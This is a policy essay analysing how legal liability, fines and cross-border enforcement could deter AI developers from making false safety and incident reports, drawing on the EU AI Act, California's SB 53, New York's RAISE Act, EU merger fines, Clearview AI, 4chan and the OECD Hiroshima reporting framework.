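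The article is less clear about statements that nobody requested. The words about incorrect information directly follow a reference to requests under Article 91, so a company could argue that they cover only its answers to those requests. A false incident report would probably still breach the duty to report serious incidents, which Article 101 covers separately. A false Model Report is harder to punish because the Code is voluntary. The office could get round this by formally requesting that the company confirm the statements in its earlier reports.

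EU merger law distinguishes between a simple request for information and one that the European Commission makes by formal decision. Under a simple request, a company risks a fine only for an incorrect or misleading answer, not merely for answering incompletely or failing to answer. For models, Article 91 of the AI Act, as the Commission publishes it, provides for only one kind of request. The letters of August 2026 were titled "Simple request for information", but the full 3% applies to them.

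The distinction does matter for AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a developer's own chatbot. Under *Article 75c*, which the Digital Omnibus added in 2026, the office can impose daily penalties for ignoring an information request only if it made the request by formal decision. The maximum fine for a false answer is also lower, at €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII*. A developer could therefore pay three times as much for a false answer about a model as for the same answer about a chatbot built on it. This gives developers a reason to say that a question was about the chatbot, so the office should state in each request which power it is using.

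### How long the Commission has to act

*AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that the draft rules gave the European Commission five years to impose a fine. The regulation the Commission adopted in July keeps that limit. The five years restart whenever the Commission takes a step in its investigation, such as requesting information or inviting the company to a structured dialogue, but the total can't exceed ten years, excluding time spent in court.

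If a company gives a false answer on 1 November 2026 and the Commission takes no action, its power to fine the company expires in November 2031. If the Commission requests more information about the matter in 2030, it has until 2035, and further steps could extend the deadline to November 2036 at the latest.

The limitation period starts when the conduct occurs rather than when it is discovered, which favours a company that can conceal its conduct for five years. If the conduct is continuing, the period starts when it ends. A failure to report an incident arguably continues until the company reports it, whereas a false answer may end on the day the company sends it. If so, the Commission could run out of time to punish a false answer while it could still punish a failure to report.

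The Commission proposed similar limits for AI systems on 12 October and planned to adopt them by the end of the year, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026).

### California and New York

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets out SB 53's ban on frontier developers making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also not mislead about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. The ban exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that sincerely believed its claim could therefore still be liable if it had no good reason to believe it.

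*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by Public.Law, allows only California's attorney general to sue and sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large developers. An earlier version of the bill had a $10 million maximum and no good-faith exception, according to the California State Assembly. A $1 million fine is almost irrelevant to the company in the running example, because the chance of detection would have to be about 98% to make it report.

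New York's RAISE Act originally banned "knowingly" false statements and omissions, according to the National Law Review. On 27 March 2026, the governor signed an amendment that replaced this with California's wording and good-faith exception (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The rule is now stricter because the attorney general no longer has to prove that a company knew its statement was false. But the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

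The amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* also starts the 72-hour reporting deadline once a company has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. The governor's earlier summary left out this condition.

| Rule | What it bans | Fault | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 101 (models) | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | Intent or negligence | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
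| AI Act, Article 75c (AI systems under the AI Office) | The same, in reply to a request | Not stated in the article | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million |
| SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or the company's framework | Exempt if in good faith and reasonable | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same as SB 53 | The same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million |

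### Statements made only to a foreign authority

Neither state's ban specifies who must receive the false statement. If a developer in San Francisco falsely told only the AI Office that it had followed its safety framework, it could in principle have broken California's law. New York's act covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, so it would apply to nearly every popular model.

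The bans cover only statements about catastrophic risk and safety frameworks, so they would still miss many false reports to Brussels. They might not cover a wrong date in a report on a smaller breach, for example. A court might also decide that a state law doesn't protect foreign officials. The attorney general would first have to learn of the false statement, which could be difficult because the AI Office must keep companies' reports confidential. An employee might reveal it, however. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law lets staff report a large developer's false statements about its framework.

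American securities law is less useful against false reports to foreign authorities. Its main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, covers deception connected with buying or selling securities, and requires intent or something close to it. A confidential report to the EU's AI Office normally doesn't reach investors, so a lie in it wouldn't deceive them. The company would risk liability if it repeated the lie in its public filings, or if it truthfully reported a breach to the AI Office but described such breaches to investors as hypothetical. The SEC found that Unisys had described actual breaches to investors as hypothetical. The federal crime of making false statements covers only statements to the US government, so a foreign authority has to rely mainly on its own law.

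### Three fines in EU merger control

The European Commission has previously fined companies for misleading it. Merging companies must give the Commission correct information, and it can fine them up to 1% of turnover if they don't. The percentages below are rough calculations based on each company's revenue in the year before the fine or, for Sigma-Aldrich, in its last full year before the takeover.

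| Company | What it concealed | How the Commission found out | Fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (2017) | It could match WhatsApp users to Facebook accounts | WhatsApp announced that it might link them | €110 million | About 0.4% |
| General Electric (2019) | It was developing a larger offshore wind turbine | A customer wrote to the Commission | €52 million | About 0.05% |
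| Sigma-Aldrich (2021) | It had a research project linked to a business it had to sell | A third party told the Commission | €7.5 million | About 0.3% |

Facebook told the European Commission in 2014 that it could not reliably match Facebook and WhatsApp accounts. Its staff knew that this was already technically possible, according to the Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017). The Commission called the breach "at least negligent", so it didn't have to prove a deliberate lie. It fined Facebook even though it accepted that the false statement had not changed its decision to approve the merger. Agence Europe's *Facebook fined €110 million for providing incorrect information when it acquired WhatsApp* reports that the fine was about half the maximum, partly because Facebook cooperated.

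When General Electric notified the European Commission on 11 January 2017 that it wanted to buy LM, a maker of turbine blades, it wrote that it had no offshore turbine in development more powerful than its 6-megawatt model. In *Case M.8436* (2019), the Commission found that General Electric was already developing and marketing a 12-megawatt one. Five days after the notification, General Electric's lawyers sent an analysis of what would happen if the company built a "hypothetical 10-12MW turbine". On 20 January, a customer told the Commission that General Electric had shown it the actual plans. The company withdrew its notification and filed a corrected one in February, but the Commission still fined it for negligence.

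Sigma-Aldrich was more calculating. The Commission had approved its takeover by Merck on condition that the companies sell part of their laboratory-chemicals business. According to a column from the competition-law publisher CPI, Sigma-Aldrich hid a project called iCap, hoping to avoid handing it over to the buyer, Honeywell. SpecChemOnline's *EC fines Sigma-Aldrich for non-disclosure* notes that the infringements involved answers to simple requests for information. Honeywell got a licence to the technology almost a year after the Commission approved the takeover, and only because a third party had spoken up (European Commission, 2017).

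These cases show that the Commission will punish a large foreign company for a negligent answer, but they are less informative about how often it catches one. The Commission reviews several hundred mergers a year, and in all three cases it depended on an outsider or the company's own later announcement to detect the false answer. A false statement about an AI developer's internal tests might never reach a customer or appear in a change to the terms of service.

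The fines also varied a lot in size. The €300m fine in the running example is half the maximum for a developer with a turnover of €20bn, so it is about as severe as Facebook's. General Electric paid only about a twentieth of the maximum. At that level, the developer's fine would be €30m, and the chance of detection needed to make the developer report would rise from 12% to 57%, even if the Commission could collect the full fine.

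By early December 2026 the European Commission had not fined any AI developer under Article 101 of the AI Act. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* describes the Commission's January investigation of X over the Grok chatbot, but that case concerns harmful images, not false reports. In the United States, the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, in March 2024 over false claims about their use of AI. The two firms paid $400,000 in total, but neither was a frontier developer and their claims did not concern safety.

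### How liability can make reports worse

Suppose a developer's tests show that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, and the developer thinks there is a 2% chance that an honest mistake has made the figure wrong. If it expects a €50m fine for an error, publishing the figure costs it €1m on average. The developer can avoid that cost by writing instead that the model refuses "the vast majority" of such requests.

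Lawyers will usually recommend vaguer wording. They may also delete an engineer's guess about what caused an incident because it could prove wrong, even though that guess may be the most useful part of the report in the first days.

Liability can also discourage testing, because a company that runs fewer tests has fewer results that could contradict its claims. A negligence rule helps if the authority treats a failure to test as carelessness. The rule works better for tests the law already requires than for extra tests a safety team might run.

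There is little direct evidence of these effects in AI. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a LessWrong post, argues that the safest response to the ban is to say nothing about catastrophic risk. This seems too pessimistic about formal reports, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. The argument is more plausible for interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary. OpenAI volunteered six embarrassing incidents in September 2026, over eight months after SB 53 took effect. But a $1 million penalty would hardly worry OpenAI, so these disclosures don't show how companies will react to a possible fine of 3% of turnover.

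### Safe harbours, corrections and signatures

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. California's good-faith exception is one, and the EU's negligence requirement has a similar effect, since a company that checked its figures carefully and still got one wrong was not negligent. The AI Office could make this protection more dependable by publishing guidance that promises not to penalise an estimate or an early theory about an incident if the company labels it as such and gives the evidence behind it. The promise shouldn't cover facts about the past, such as the date of an alert. American securities law similarly protects companies' forecasts if they come with meaningful warnings, but many companies now routinely attach pages of standard warnings, so the office should ask for evidence instead.

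Companies should also have to correct their mistakes. Under SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and New York's act, a developer "may" file an amended incident report when it learns more, but doesn't have to. New York charges large developers $1,000 for each day they leave false information uncorrected, but only in a registration statement, which covers matters such as ownership and contact details. A better rule would give companies perhaps five working days to correct an error in any report, with no fine for an honest mistake that they correct before anyone else exposes it. General Electric wouldn't have qualified for this exemption, because it corrected its notification only after its customer had written to the Commission.

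The most promising remedy is to make a named officer certify each report. Since 2002, the chief executives and finance chiefs of companies listed in the United States have had to certify their financial reports, and can go to prison for knowingly signing a false one. An AI developer's head of safety could similarly sign a statement every three months that the company has reported every incident it was required to, and list the teams that were asked. If the company had left out an incident, the signed statement would be false, and the authority would have more than a missing report as evidence of wrongdoing.

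A company might respond by keeping bad news from the person who signs. To prevent this, the heads of the security, research and monitoring teams should each sign for their own part. The AI Office can probably already demand a complete list of incidents under Article 91, but the article doesn't clearly let it choose who must sign. It could ask the Code's signatories to agree to have these team heads sign, starting with the companies that say they are transparent.

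## Collecting penalties across borders

A fine for a false report deters a company only if the company expects to pay it. By October 2026 Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had imposed 31 fines on 11 companies under the Online Safety Act, which requires websites to protect users from illegal and harmful content. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee, put the total at more than £7 million. Two companies had paid £135,000 between them, about 2% of the total.

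The figure is so low partly because Ofcom started by fining small sites that posed particular risks, most of which are based abroad. Ofcom expects large companies to pay more readily, since they usually have British assets that it can pursue.

### From decision to payment

| Stage | What the authority has to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Show that its law covers the company | The company argues that the law doesn't reach it |
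| Service | Deliver the documents in a way that courts accept | The company has no local address, or hides who owns it |
| Appeal | Defend the fine in its own courts | The case takes years, or the court cuts the fine |
| Recognition | Persuade a foreign court to treat the fine as a debt | The foreign court refuses to enforce penalties |
| Seizure | Find and take money or property | The company has moved its assets |

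An authority doesn't need a foreign court to recognise its fine if the company has enough assets in the authority's own country. Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn't pay a fine* (2026) calls this route "relatively straightforward". A British court confirms the debt, and bailiffs can then seize and sell the company's property. Otherwise, Ofcom often has to work with foreign police and private investigators just to find out whom to pursue. Appeals are therefore what usually delays collection from a company with local assets, while collection from other companies usually stops at the recognition stage.

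The European Commission is well placed to collect fines inside the EU. The EU treaties make its fines enforceable through the courts of every member state, which check only that the decision is authentic. A company that appeals must normally pay the fine provisionally or provide a bank guarantee, so it gains little by prolonging the case.

### Why foreign courts won't collect fines

In 1825 the US Supreme Court stated the rule that still blocks collection of most of these fines: "The courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." The Court explained which laws count as penal in *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892).

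Henry Attrill, a director of a New York company, signed a sworn certificate that investors had paid in all of its $700,000 capital, when they had paid in nothing. New York law made officers who signed false certificates of this kind liable for the company's debts. Collis Huntington, who had lent the company $100,000, won a judgment against Attrill in New York and tried to collect it in Maryland. Maryland's highest court refused, because it considered the liability a penalty.

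The Supreme Court disagreed. It asked whether the law punished an offence against the public or gave a remedy to someone the offence had injured. Huntington was recovering his own loan, so the judgment was not penal. The Court contrasted this with an earlier case in which Wisconsin had penalised an out-of-state insurer for not filing an annual statement about its business. No private person had been injured in that case, and the state had brought it and would keep the money.

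An AI Office fine for a missing incident report would closely resemble Wisconsin's. Both old cases were between American states, but American courts apply the same test to foreign governments. They also refuse to collect foreign taxes, for similar reasons. Judges don't want to further another government's interests or decide which foreign policies deserve their help. English courts have much the same rule, so a Californian fine would be hard to collect in London too.

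*Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR* (Kastlová, 2024), written for the EU's data protection regulators, concluded that American courts would very probably not enforce the regulators' fines. California, Delaware, New York and 26 other states have adopted a model law on foreign judgments that excludes fines and other penalties. A court could still enforce a fine out of comity, or courtesy between nations, but Kastlová knew of no American court that had done so. A statute from 2000 lets foreign governments ask the US attorney general to help enforce certain penal judgments (Transnational Litigation Blog, *A Primer on Foreign Judgments*), but Congress wrote it for confiscating the proceeds of crime.

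Compensation is easier to collect across a border than a penalty. In 2001 an Arizona court enforced a Canadian judgment for nearly $500,000 in favour of Alberta's securities regulator, which had charged a man for the cost of investigating his fraud. An AI regulator could similarly bill a developer for an investigation that its false report made necessary. In the running example, if the authority could collect a €10m bill but none of the fine, the required chance of detection would still be 80%. Legislators could also let the victims of an incident sue for losses caused by a late report, which would be a private remedy like Huntington's.

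### What an authorised representative can do

Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before it puts a general-purpose model on the market. The representative must check that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and met its other duties. It must also keep a copy of the documentation for ten years and give the AI Office information on request. The office can send its questions to the representative instead of the provider.

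This largely solves the problem of serving legal documents, since the office can send them to an address in the EU where someone must answer. The representative must also resign if it believes the provider is breaking the Act, and tell the office why. A resignation would therefore be a useful warning, although a representative that depends on the provider's fees may be slow to resign.

The article doesn't make the representative pay the provider's fines, and a representative may be a small firm with few assets. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, lets authorities hold a platform's representative liable for the platform's breaches. The AI Act could copy this rule, but it would help only if representatives also needed enough money or insurance to cover the fines.

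A provider can also fail to appoint a representative. The Dutch data protection authority fined Locatefamily.com, a website that published people's addresses, €525,000 for having no EU representative under the GDPR. The authority then had to ask how it could collect the money abroad, which is one reason Kastlová wrote the report. Providers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt from Article 54 unless the model poses systemic risk.

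### Clearview AI

Clearview AI is an American company that collects photographs of faces from the internet and lets police forces search them. Its European fines show that an authority can do little against a company with no local assets or customers.

| Authority | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20m (2022) | Not appealed or paid |
| Greece | €20m (2022) | Not appealed or paid |
| France | €20m (2022), plus €5.2m for non-compliance (2023) | Not appealed or paid |
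| Netherlands | €30.5m (2024), plus up to about €5m for non-compliance | Not appealed or paid |
| United Kingdom | £7.5m (2022) | Still in the courts |

Solomon (2025), an investigative news outlet, found in April 2025 that Clearview had not paid its EU fines and did not appear to have deleted Europeans' data. noyb, an Austrian privacy group, later wrote that the company was still ignoring the authorities.

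In Britain, Clearview appealed its fine, and a tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Information Commissioner had no jurisdiction over the company. The Upper Tribunal largely reversed this in October 2025, holding that Clearview's work was related to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain and that serving foreign police forces did not exempt it. But the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) explains that the ruling settled only jurisdiction, and that the lower tribunal must still decide the appeal against the fine.

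Clearview then took the question of jurisdiction to the Court of Appeal, which listed a three-day hearing from 19 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). So the courts were still deciding jurisdiction over the British fine more than four years after the Commissioner imposed it. If the Commissioner wins, an American court will probably still treat the fine as penal. A ruling in the Commissioner's favour would be more useful against other foreign companies that do have British assets.

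The Dutch authority banned the use of Clearview and warned that companies working with it could face "hefty fines", Fortune (2024) reported. That would worry a company with many Dutch customers, but Clearview has little business in the EU to lose. It also has no British presence or British police clients, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. Clearview's chief legal officer called the Dutch decision "unenforceable", according to Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*, and so far the fine has not been collected.

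Americans who sued Clearview over the same practice did better. TRT World reports that the company settled a US class action in March 2025 by giving the people in its database a 23% stake. The plaintiffs sought a private remedy in a court with power over Clearview's assets.

### 4chan

In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for failing to comply with two formal requests for information, and threatened a further £100 a day, as BetaNews' *UK regulators hit 4chan with paltry fine for failure to comply* reported. Ofcom later confirmed that the daily penalties had reached their £6,000 maximum. In March 2026 it fined the site another £520,000, including £450,000 for not checking users' ages, according to Engadget's *UK fines 4chan nearly $700,000 for failing its online safety act obligations*.

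4chan has refused to pay. When Ofcom renewed its demand in July, the site's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster (Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*).

4chan had also sued Ofcom in Washington. The court dismissed the case but added that American courts generally don't enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and needn't enforce penal ones in any event. Byrne (2026) quotes these remarks in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*. He also quotes testimony from Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, that if foreign courts get in the way, Ofcom may at some point have to accept that it can't recover the money. "Defeat" is Byrne's own partisan description, the court's remarks aren't binding, and Dawes was speaking conditionally. But Byrne is very likely right that an American court wouldn't collect this fine.

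An unpaid fine can still have an effect. A pornography site introduced age checks as Ofcom (2026) fined it £730,000, including £30,000 for ignoring a request for information. Of the other sites Ofcom has fined, four blocked British users and three carried on unchanged, according to a report quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). A site that blocks British users gives Ofcom part of what it wants, because Ofcom is trying to keep people in Britain away from harmful content, but an authority that wants to know what happened inside an AI developer learns nothing if the developer leaves.

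### Ireland's uncollected billions

Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) has imposed some of the largest fines under the GDPR. By 20 April 2026 it had imposed €4.04bn in fines and collected about €20m, or 0.5%. DPC's *Fines* shows a different problem from Ofcom's, although the DPC's collection record looks even worse.

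| Status in April 2026 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Under appeal | €4,018m | 99.5% |
| Collected | €20.1m | 0.5% |
| Awaiting confirmation by a court | €0.13m | Less than 0.01% |

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) lists no company as refusing to pay. Irish law forbids it to collect a fine during an appeal, and a court must confirm even an unappealed fine before the DPC can collect it. The DPC had collected more than 99% of the €20.2m in fines that were not under appeal, including €17m from Meta. In September, it fined Google another €403m (Euronews' *Another Big Tech fine* (2026)).

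The collection rate for the €4bn is therefore unknown. It could be close to 100% if the DPC wins its cases, because the companies have Irish subsidiaries and assets. But the appeals are slow. WhatsApp was still contesting a €225m fine from August 2021 almost five years later.

Delay lowers the real value of a fine. If a company can earn 8% a year on its money, a €300m fine paid five years late costs it the equivalent of only about €204m today, unless it also owes interest. In the running example, this raises the chance of detection needed to deter the company from 12% to about 16%. Delay therefore weakens deterrence much less than a refusal to pay, but it would still change the company's decision if the actual chance of detection were 15%.

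### Three developers compared

In the running example, the collection rate depends on what the developer has within the authority's reach. The rates below are rough judgements for three imaginary developers, each facing the same €300m fine and €40m reporting cost.

| Developer | Collection rate (c) | Cost if the truth comes out | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large local assets and sales | 0.9 | €310m | 13% |
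| Users, but no local presence | 0.1 | €70m | 57% |
| Publishes open weights only | 0.01 | €43m | 93% |

The developer with local assets can't easily avoid paying, so its rate is below 1 only because a court might cancel or reduce the fine. The developer with users but no local presence gets 0.1, which is between the share of Ofcom's fines that has been paid by value (2%) and the share of fined companies that have paid (18%). The authority might also intercept money that local customers owe this developer. The open-weights developer has no local revenue to intercept, and gets 0.01 because there is a small chance that it will later want to do business there.

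If the chance of detection is 15%, only the developer with local assets would report an incident. That developer is also the most likely to have local staff who might reveal a secret, so the authority may be least able both to detect concealment by the other developers and to collect penalties from them.

Publishing open weights doesn't by itself prevent regulators from collecting a fine. Mistral publishes open weights, but its headquarters are in Paris, where French courts can enforce a Commission fine. Reporting may also cost an open-weights developer less. If a report cost it only €5m, the required chance of detection would fall from 93% to about 63%.

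### Substitutes for collecting the fine

A government can exclude a developer from its market without a foreign court. For the developer with users but no presence in the country, the threat of losing a €100m market if it doesn't pay the fine cuts the required chance of detection from 57% to 29%. Raising the fine above €100m has no further effect, because no company should pay more to stay in a market than the market is worth to it.

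If a model runs on the developer's own servers, the Commission could enforce a ban by having internet providers block access. People can get round a block with a virtual private network, but businesses that need contracts, support and legal certainty mostly won't. Ofcom can ask a court to block a site that continues to break the rules, but not one that has merely failed to pay a fine. Griffiths suggests letting Ofcom seek a block for non-payment too. AI regulators should have the same power, since a developer could otherwise correct its report and ignore the fine.

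Withdrawing an open model is much harder, because people will already have copies. The authority would have to regulate the companies that distribute or run it. For example, it could forbid cloud providers in the EU from offering the model, or require websites hosting it to remove the download page. This would stop most commercial use but not someone running a copy at home. It would also burden local companies that had done nothing wrong, so the authority should warn them and give them time to switch.

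Governments can also refuse to buy from a developer that has misled them. EU procurement law lets public bodies exclude companies for grave professional misconduct. The developer may lose little business at first, but banks and hospitals may follow the government's example. A government would need evidence and a fair procedure to exclude a developer, because trade agreements give many foreign companies a right to compete for its contracts.

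Authorities could also make developers deposit money before they enter the market. US importers already post bonds with customs to guarantee that they will pay what they owe. If the developer with no local presence had to post a €100m bond, the authority could take that sum and expect to collect a tenth of the other €200m. The collection rate would rise from 0.1 to 0.4, and the required chance of detection would fall from 57% to 25%. A bank might charge 1% a year, or €1m, to guarantee the bond. That is trivial for a frontier developer but could keep out a small one, so the bond should increase with revenue. Bonds don't suit developers that only publish open weights, because they can publish from anywhere without anyone's permission.

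Personal liability affects executives who want to travel. Because the EU fines hadn't worked, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, who could face prison if convicted. The Dutch authority also said it was considering whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. Extradition from the United States is unlikely, but an executive who can't safely attend a meeting in Paris has a reason to settle. The AI Act's fines over general-purpose models apply only to providers, so EU governments would have to base personal liability on other laws. They should reserve it for deliberate lies, since the threat of prison for an honest mistake would lead developers to write even vaguer reports.

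The developer's home government can do most of this more easily, if it wants to. Kastlová recommends asking the US Federal Trade Commission for help. The FTC has agreements with the Dutch and Irish data protection authorities, but they are voluntary and cover only conduct that is illegal in both countries. Few American laws forbid making a false report to the EU, and an administration that objects to European fines is unlikely to help collect them.

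### How the United States made Volkswagen pay

After Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had cheated on emissions tests for its diesel cars, it agreed to spend up to $14.7bn to buy back or repair cars in America, compensate owners and reduce pollution. In January 2017 it also agreed to pay $4.3bn in criminal and civil penalties and to accept an independent monitor for three years. The American authorities didn't have to ask a German court to enforce either agreement.

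The United States accounted for only about 6% of the cars the Volkswagen group sold in 2016, but the company had a factory in Tennessee, hundreds of dealers and a large lending business there. US regulators had also refused to approve its new diesel models. The effect of market dependence is hard to separate from that of seizable assets, because leaving would have meant abandoning both customers and property.

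The case also shows how far personal liability reaches. The FBI arrested Oliver Schmidt, a Volkswagen manager, in Miami on his way home from a holiday, and a judge later sentenced him to seven years in prison. American prosecutors also charged Martin Winterkorn, the former chief executive, but he stayed in Germany, which doesn't extradite its citizens to the United States.

Google resembles Volkswagen in this respect because it has large offices, data centres and advertising revenue in Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic have European offices and many paying customers there, but most of their staff and computing power are in the United States. For them, losing the European market is probably a bigger threat than seizure.

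### Trade threats and the European reply

A fine can also fail because a government decides not to impose or collect it. In February 2025, President Trump issued a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to European fines. After the Commission fined Google €2.95bn that September, he threatened a trade investigation. In December 2025, after a €120m fine on X, the US trade representative threatened fees and restrictions on European companies, naming SAP, Spotify and Mistral among others. The State Department also barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, from entering the United States.

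As of October 2026, two bills before Congress, the GRANITE and HOMEFRONT Acts, would remove foreign regulators' immunity and let Americans sue them in federal court over their orders. Byrne describes GRANITE as protection against foreign censorship, so it might not cover a demand for an AI developer's incident logs. But a regulator with assets in the United States would have to consider the risk of a lawsuit before making such a demand.

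American critics argue that European rules fall mostly on American companies. The Irish figures partly support them, since American-owned companies account for about 78% of the money under appeal. The EU replies that it applies the same rules to everyone who does business there. Almost all of the other 22% comes from fines on TikTok, which had a Chinese owner. American companies also run most of the largest platforms, so even a neutral law would affect them most.

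Another American objection is that fines based on worldwide turnover punish companies for sales that have nothing to do with Europe. This concern is reasonable when the breach is small. But a fine based only on local sales might be too small to influence a global company, and the United States hasn't limited its own penalties in this way. In 2014 it made the French bank BNP Paribas pay almost $9bn for breaking American sanctions, largely by handling dollar transactions for foreign clients.

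The threats have not stopped European enforcement. In July 2026 the EU imposed a record fine on Google, and Google's European competitors prepared to claim damages (Euronews' *Google rivals in Europe line up for damages after record EU fine* (2026)). The EU also has an anti-coercion law that lets it respond to economic pressure with trade restrictions, including on services.

However, political pressure can weaken deterrence without stopping every fine. If a developer with large local assets thinks there is a 50% chance that the Commission will drop its fine to avoid a trade dispute, the collection rate it expects falls from 0.9 to 0.45. The chance of detection needed to deter it then rises from 13% to about 23%. For such a developer, political pressure may weaken deterrence more than any rule about foreign judgments.

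### What the host country loses

A country that excludes a developer from its market can lose more than the developer does. Suppose a developer earns €100m a year in a country, but its customers there would lose €400m a year if they had to use the next best model. The developer may then doubt that the government would carry out a threat to exclude it.

How much a country loses by excluding a developer depends on how good the competing models are. If another company's model is nearly as good, customers can switch easily, so the developer loses revenue and the country loses little. If the excluded model is far ahead, the country's hospitals, researchers and cyber-defenders could be left with weaker tools than their counterparts abroad. The threat of exclusion is therefore weakest against the leading developer, whose models the authority probably most wants to know about.

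An authority can make the threat more believable by starting small. It could first bar the developer from public contracts, then from signing new customers, and only then restrict service to existing ones, with exceptions for essential services. If a developer earns €100m a year and a ban on new customers cost it 20% of that, it would lose €20m a year. That loss might well be enough to make it hand over the missing logs, though not to make it pay a €300m fine.

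## What international bodies can do with company reports

International bodies can ask every AI developer the same questions, publish the answers and compare them. They usually can't bar a developer they distrust from public contracts, as even a small country can. They can demand documents, inspect sites or punish anyone only if their member governments give them the power, as states did when they agreed to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to their nuclear plants. No international body has comparable rights over AI developers.

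### The Hiroshima reporting framework

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers through the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). It later asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to find a way to monitor the code. The OECD launched a questionnaire in February 2025 and publishes each company's answers. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) counted 39 questions in the first version, on subjects such as risk testing, security, incidents and the labelling of AI-generated content.

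Organisations filed 25 reports in 2025. On 2 October 2026 the OECD published another 31, under a simplified version 2.0, and four more followed by late November. The OECD's list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and apparently Google, along with the Paris public transport operator and a South Korean school. Meta, SpaceXAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers are missing. The Chinese developers may not have refused to report, because the first version was open only to organisations from countries that belonged to the OECD or a related partnership, or had adopted the OECD's AI principles, and China met none of these conditions.

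Mistral was one of more than 50 organisations that pledged in May to file using the new version, according to the OECD (2026). Fewer than half of them had filed by late November. The others still have time, because the deadline for the next analysis has moved from 1 September to 15 January 2027.

The OECD invites companies to update their reports every year but can't require them to. Almost 18 months passed between OpenAI's two reports, and both the Hugging Face breach and the wiki takeover happened in that time. Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest reports came out on the same day, but Anthropic's covers the second quarter of 2026 and OpenAI's covers the third, so Anthropic may have written its answers before the July incidents and OpenAI after them.

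The OECD's disclaimer states that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" companies' answers before publishing them. In the first version of its *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, companies ticked a box to confirm that their answers were accurate "to the best of your knowledge". The framework has no penalty for a false answer, but a member country's law might. If a large developer published a materially false answer about catastrophic risk, California's attorney general could probably sue it under SB 53.

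### Two companies' answers to the same question

The first version included questions about whether companies share information about AI incidents with others "as appropriate" and whether they report incidents publicly. OpenAI and Anthropic answered in April 2025.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says the company shares information "when appropriate", through direct messages to customers and partners, disclosures to regulators where the law requires them, and public posts about incidents with a broader impact. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) refers readers to a section of the company's website and adds that Anthropic has signed an information-sharing agreement as a member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

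| Claim | What an outsider can check | What an outsider can't check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI publishes posts about incidents with a broader impact | Whether it has published any | Which incidents it left out |
| OpenAI makes disclosures that the law requires | Each regulator can check its own files | Whether it made all of them |
| OpenAI logs and reviews "significant" incidents (from a related answer) | Little, without access to its records | Which incidents it considered significant |
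| Anthropic has signed an agreement to share information | Other members can confirm it | What Anthropic has shared, unless a member reveals it |
| Anthropic's website describes its practices | What the website says now | Whether Anthropic follows those practices |

OpenAI's weeks of silence about the wiki are consistent with its answer, because the company decides when disclosure is appropriate. The OECD is partly to blame, since it put "as appropriate" in the question. It could instead ask how many times in the past year a company's models reached outside systems without permission, and which authorities the company told each time. A victim or a regulator could then disprove a false answer.

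Anthropic's answer has a different weakness, since the company can change it after filing. By 2026 Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page discussed how the company complies with SB 53, a law that California had not yet passed when Anthropic filed its report. A reader who follows the link in the report gets newer information but can't tell from it what Anthropic was promising in April 2025. The OECD could solve this by keeping a dated copy of every page that a company cites.

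Bogen and colleagues list Anthropic's report at 10 pages, against 28 for Google, 30 for OpenAI and 60 for Microsoft. Anthropic's short answers don't show that it is more secretive, because its website may contain as much information as the longer reports. About a third of the 24 reports they studied relied heavily on links. Thirteen described practices across the whole company, one concentrated on particular models, and the others did some of both, so even the longer reports are hard to compare.

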